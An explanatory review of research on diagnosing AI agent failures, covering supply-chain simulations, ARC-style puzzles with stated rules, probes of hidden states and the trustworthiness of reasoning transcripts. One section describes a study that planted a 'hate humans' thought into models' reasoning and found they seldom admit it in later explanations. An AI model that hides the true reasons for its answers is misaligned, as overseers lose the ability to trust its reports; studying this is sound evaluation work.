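All four models named most of the problems, usually in the week they began. Grok and DeepSeek named them slightly sooner but still spent more on average than the rule that ignores symptoms. DeepSeek's average is poor largely because of some very bad histories, since its median skill was 0.15. In one of those histories, it correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure, then locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew units in, and ordered 80 more when 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week.

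Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail at control, meaning the choice of action, rather than at estimating the hidden state. The case for poor control is good, but even when the reference is fair, an agent may fall short of it partly by drawing worse inferences from the same symptoms. The conclusion therefore depends on the detection rates, which are coarse. A model gets credit for naming the port even if it misjudges how long the congestion will last. The measure also ignores false alarms, so an agent that named all six factors every week would score 100%.

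The reference has an advantage over the models because it uses the true parameters of the simulation, such as the 85% chance that a congested port stays congested for another week. The models get only a description in words, as Deb and Krishnan disclose. In one history, Claude Sonnet 5 had been out of stock for two weeks and ordered nothing, because it counted 104 units stuck behind the congestion it had diagnosed. It may have failed to act on its diagnosis or misjudged when the port would clear. Giving the models the parameters and rerunning the test would help distinguish these explanations.

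A second measure needs even more careful interpretation. Deb and Krishnan calculate how often an agent ran out of stock in a week when it had correctly named a problem. In the histories with long disruptions, this happened in 34% to 43% of such weeks. But every model ran out more often in weeks when it named the problem than in stressed weeks when it missed it (34% against 19% for Claude), presumably because severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. Some shortages also resulted from orders placed weeks earlier. The measure also ignores overspending, which is why Grok has the lowest rate of the four models despite a skill below zero.

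### When the facts settle the action

A correct diagnosis followed by a wrong action is evidence that an agent failed to act on its knowledge only if the diagnosis determines what to do. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, turn this into a test that doesn't involve the model. The evaluator groups all the situations that share correct answers to the fact questions, with the goal and the rest of the context held fixed. If at least one action is right in all of them, the facts are sufficient. Naming a factor in STOCKTAKE would probably fail this test, since "supplier trouble" covers both a supplier that will recover within weeks and one that has gone out of business.

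Li and colleagues tested 17 fast systems, with GPT-6.1 for comparison. Most of the fast systems were models that pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning. In 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service and other settings, they asked separately for the next action and for facts such as whether the last action had worked. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of the wrong actions came in situations where the system got every fact right.

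They then built situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules determined the right action. One commercial system, JEV, answered the fact questions almost perfectly and always chose the right action from a list of the facts, but its accuracy was only 79.1% when it worked from the full history. Adding JEV's own earlier answers to that history raised its accuracy to 96.8%. JEV had already worked out everything in those answers, so it could evidently read the facts but had failed to combine them. GPT-6.1 barely improved when given its own answers, because most of its errors here were misreadings, which those answers repeated.

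On ordinary household tasks, listing the relevant facts raised JEV's success by only about 5 points, whereas stating the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or taking it to an appliance, raised it by 16. JEV itself named the right sub-goal only 66.8% of the time. Many failures in which JEV seemed to have the information it needed but not act on it were therefore planning failures. The same may be true of the microservice repairs, where even a fixed rule given the correct diagnosis often selected an invalid repair.

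### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A model can also be right for the wrong reason, which a success rate can't show. Beger and colleagues tested three models from 2025 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple grid puzzles built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside", and asked them to state a rule in words with each answer. The researchers judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or didn't fit them. In one puzzle, the solver should return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 found the rarest colour codes, sorted them and returned the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

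The table gives the results with a medium reasoning setting and access to code.

| Model | Text: correct answers | Text: share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Images: correct answers | Images: intended rule stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

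When the puzzles are given as text, accuracy overstates the models' understanding of the intended ideas. o3 scored slightly above the human average of 73%, but it gave both a correct answer and the intended rule on at most about 55% of the puzzles. Among people's correct answers, only about 7% came with an unintended or wrong rule, although another 19% came with rules that nobody could classify. The comparison is also uneven because the people saw coloured pictures, while the models saw digits, which make rules about numbers more likely.

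With images, accuracy understates how often the models identified the intended rule. Gemini stated that rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. Perception was part of the problem, since the models often got the grid size wrong. But o3 failed to state the intended rule on 60% of the puzzles, so seeing the test grid correctly would not alone have fixed every failure.

The rules the models stated seem to be fair evidence of how they reached their answers. In over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, the model's grid matched its stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct. The classification of a single puzzle is less stable. When the models repeated 48 of the text puzzles, only slightly more than half of the eligible ones were classified the same way in all three runs.

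Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested whether models had grasped the puzzles' rules without asking them to state any. They generated 1,600 new puzzles in text form, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It solved 63.5% of the grids overall, so if its errors had been random and equally likely on every grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. It therefore apparently had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial one for many others. Testing one grid per puzzle could not have distinguished the two.

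### Reading a model's internal state

A model may hold information that it never states. As it processes an input, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from such a list h. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

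Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b using examples where they know the answer, then test the probe on new examples. The model doesn't change. For the shop agent, they might test whether a probe can read "disk full" from the hidden states that follow the screenshot.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, 2026) asked Qwen3.5 models whether proposed answers to planning questions were valid, and trained probes to classify the same answers. On average, the probes were right 66% of the time and the models 50%. They report how often the model was wrong while the probe was right, and how often both were wrong. The frequencies of the other two combinations follow from the averages.

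| | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

The researchers call the 32% externalization failures, in which the model represents the correct judgement but doesn't express it. They take the 18% as cases where the information is absent. However, two unrelated sets of judgements with these success rates would produce almost the same table, with 33% in the top right cell (0.66 × 0.50). The table fits equally well with a model that ignores its own correct judgement and a model that never made the judgement, where the probe computes it from simpler information in the hidden states.

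In another experiment from the same work, the researchers gave one of the models a correct, complete list of the facts or actions reachable in each problem. They expected the list to fix mainly the wrong answers on questions where the probe had also failed, because there the model presumably lacked the information. The list fixed 14.3% of those and 12.2% of the wrong answers on questions where the probe had been right, a difference well within chance. The probe's labels therefore didn't help predict which failures the list would fix.

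### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

The general objection to probes is that they can decode information the model doesn't use. One check is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input instead of the hidden states. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this for games where a model has to work out what type of opponent it faces. The raw-input probe stayed near chance on the opponent's type, while the hidden-state probe did much better, so the model must have done some of the inference. Acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised the model's payoff in about 95% of games.

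This rules out a probe that computes the belief itself, but the decoded belief may still have no influence on the action. A stronger test is to change the hidden states and see whether the model acts differently. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a key and a locked door. Probes on its hidden states detected whether the agent had the key, with 100% accuracy before it reasoned and 89.5% afterwards. Despite this accuracy, the tested edits to the hidden states gave the researchers only limited control over the agent's next move, while replacing part of its written reasoning with text from another decision strongly redirected it.

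A positive result from such a test can also mean less than it seems to. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) showed models pictures of cards with prices, weights and other details, and asked for a set that met several conditions. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly on its own but chose a valid set from eight only 19.75% of the time. Giving it the cards as text raised this to 33.5%, so by the definition based on oracle observations only 17% of its failures were perceptual.

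The researchers also examined cases where a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed after they changed one card to look temptingly cheap. They replaced the model's hidden states with those from the unchanged picture. At the first layer tested, this repaired 96% of the failures, while states from an unrelated picture repaired none. But replacing every state that early is close to showing the model the easier, unchanged picture. The result therefore shows that the choice depended on the input, but it doesn't show that the model had already found the solution and ignored it.

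There is good evidence that models can encode visual information and still answer as if they hadn't seen it. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested two Qwen models on pictures in which the number of parts differs from the familiar one, such as a drawing of a dog with five legs. When the models gave the familiar number, a probe at some middle layer gave the true number a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger. Later layers favoured the familiar number. The probes were small neural networks, which can compute more of the answer themselves than linear probes can.

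*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure with chest X-rays. Two models almost never reported a collapsed lung. A linear probe on their last layer gave a higher score to an X-ray with a collapsed lung than to one without in 72% to 75% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This signal was weaker than in the models that did report the condition, so the two models may have represented the condition poorly as well as failing to report it.

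An accurate written description would probably correct many of these answers, and an evaluator would then count the failures as perceptual. Probes can divide perceptual failures further. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses them on charts to distinguish information that the vision component never encoded from information that was encoded but that the language model failed to extract. A sharper image might help with the first problem but probably not with the second.

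### How far to trust a transcript

Most evaluators can't inspect hidden states because the leading developers don't release their models' weights. They rely on what the model writes, as ARC Prize did when it looked for the causes of failure in ARC-AGI-3 replays. Written reasoning influences answers, but a model may leave out that influence when it later explains its reasons.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted sentences in the private reasoning of three open models. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, the models almost always included Einstein. They usually left him out after a planted thought that they must avoid him because he was human and they hated humans. Across 50 questions of this kind, the models mentioned the planted reason in only 1% to 18% of their explanations, depending on the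 model. With milder planted reasons, the range was 14% to 71%.

The planted thoughts were artificial, and a model may be unable to recognise an inserted sentence as the cause of its answer. Still, an evaluator should give more weight to reasoning written before the action than to an explanation requested afterwards. STOCKTAKE's rationales fall between the two, since the agent submits each one with its order. Deb and Krishnan treat them as a lower bound on what the agent knows, because it may track a problem without mentioning it.

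Omissions can also bias how failures are divided between perception and reasoning. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites earlier research in which vision-language models mentioned the image cues behind their answers even less often than the text cues. A transcript may therefore contain a tidy argument without mentioning the visual detail that decided the answer.

Labeling the transcripts adds another source of error. In STOCKTAKE, a small language model recorded which problems each rationale named. A second model given 100 of the same rationales produced an identical list only 43% of the time. The two agreed 89% of the time on the problems that were really present, which are the ones the results depend on. Another reader might also have chosen different labels for the hand-sorted errors in the ARC-style puzzles.

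A scoring rule can also credit a model with knowledge it may not have. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports a "knowledge-to-action gap" in 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer treatment decisions, depending on the model. Its scorer counted a case when the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision didn't follow it. Where guidelines allowed several treatments, though, models tended to list the correct one among the others and then ask for more information. Those cases may reflect indecision rather than a failure to act on knowledge.

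The answer key also needs checking. Li and colleagues recalculated the best moves in a set of text-based cooking games and found that many of GPT-6.1's supposed errors were not errors. Among those it made after reading every fact correctly, 96% were as good as the moves in the key. An evaluator who trusted the key would have reported a knowing-doing gap that hardly existed in these games.
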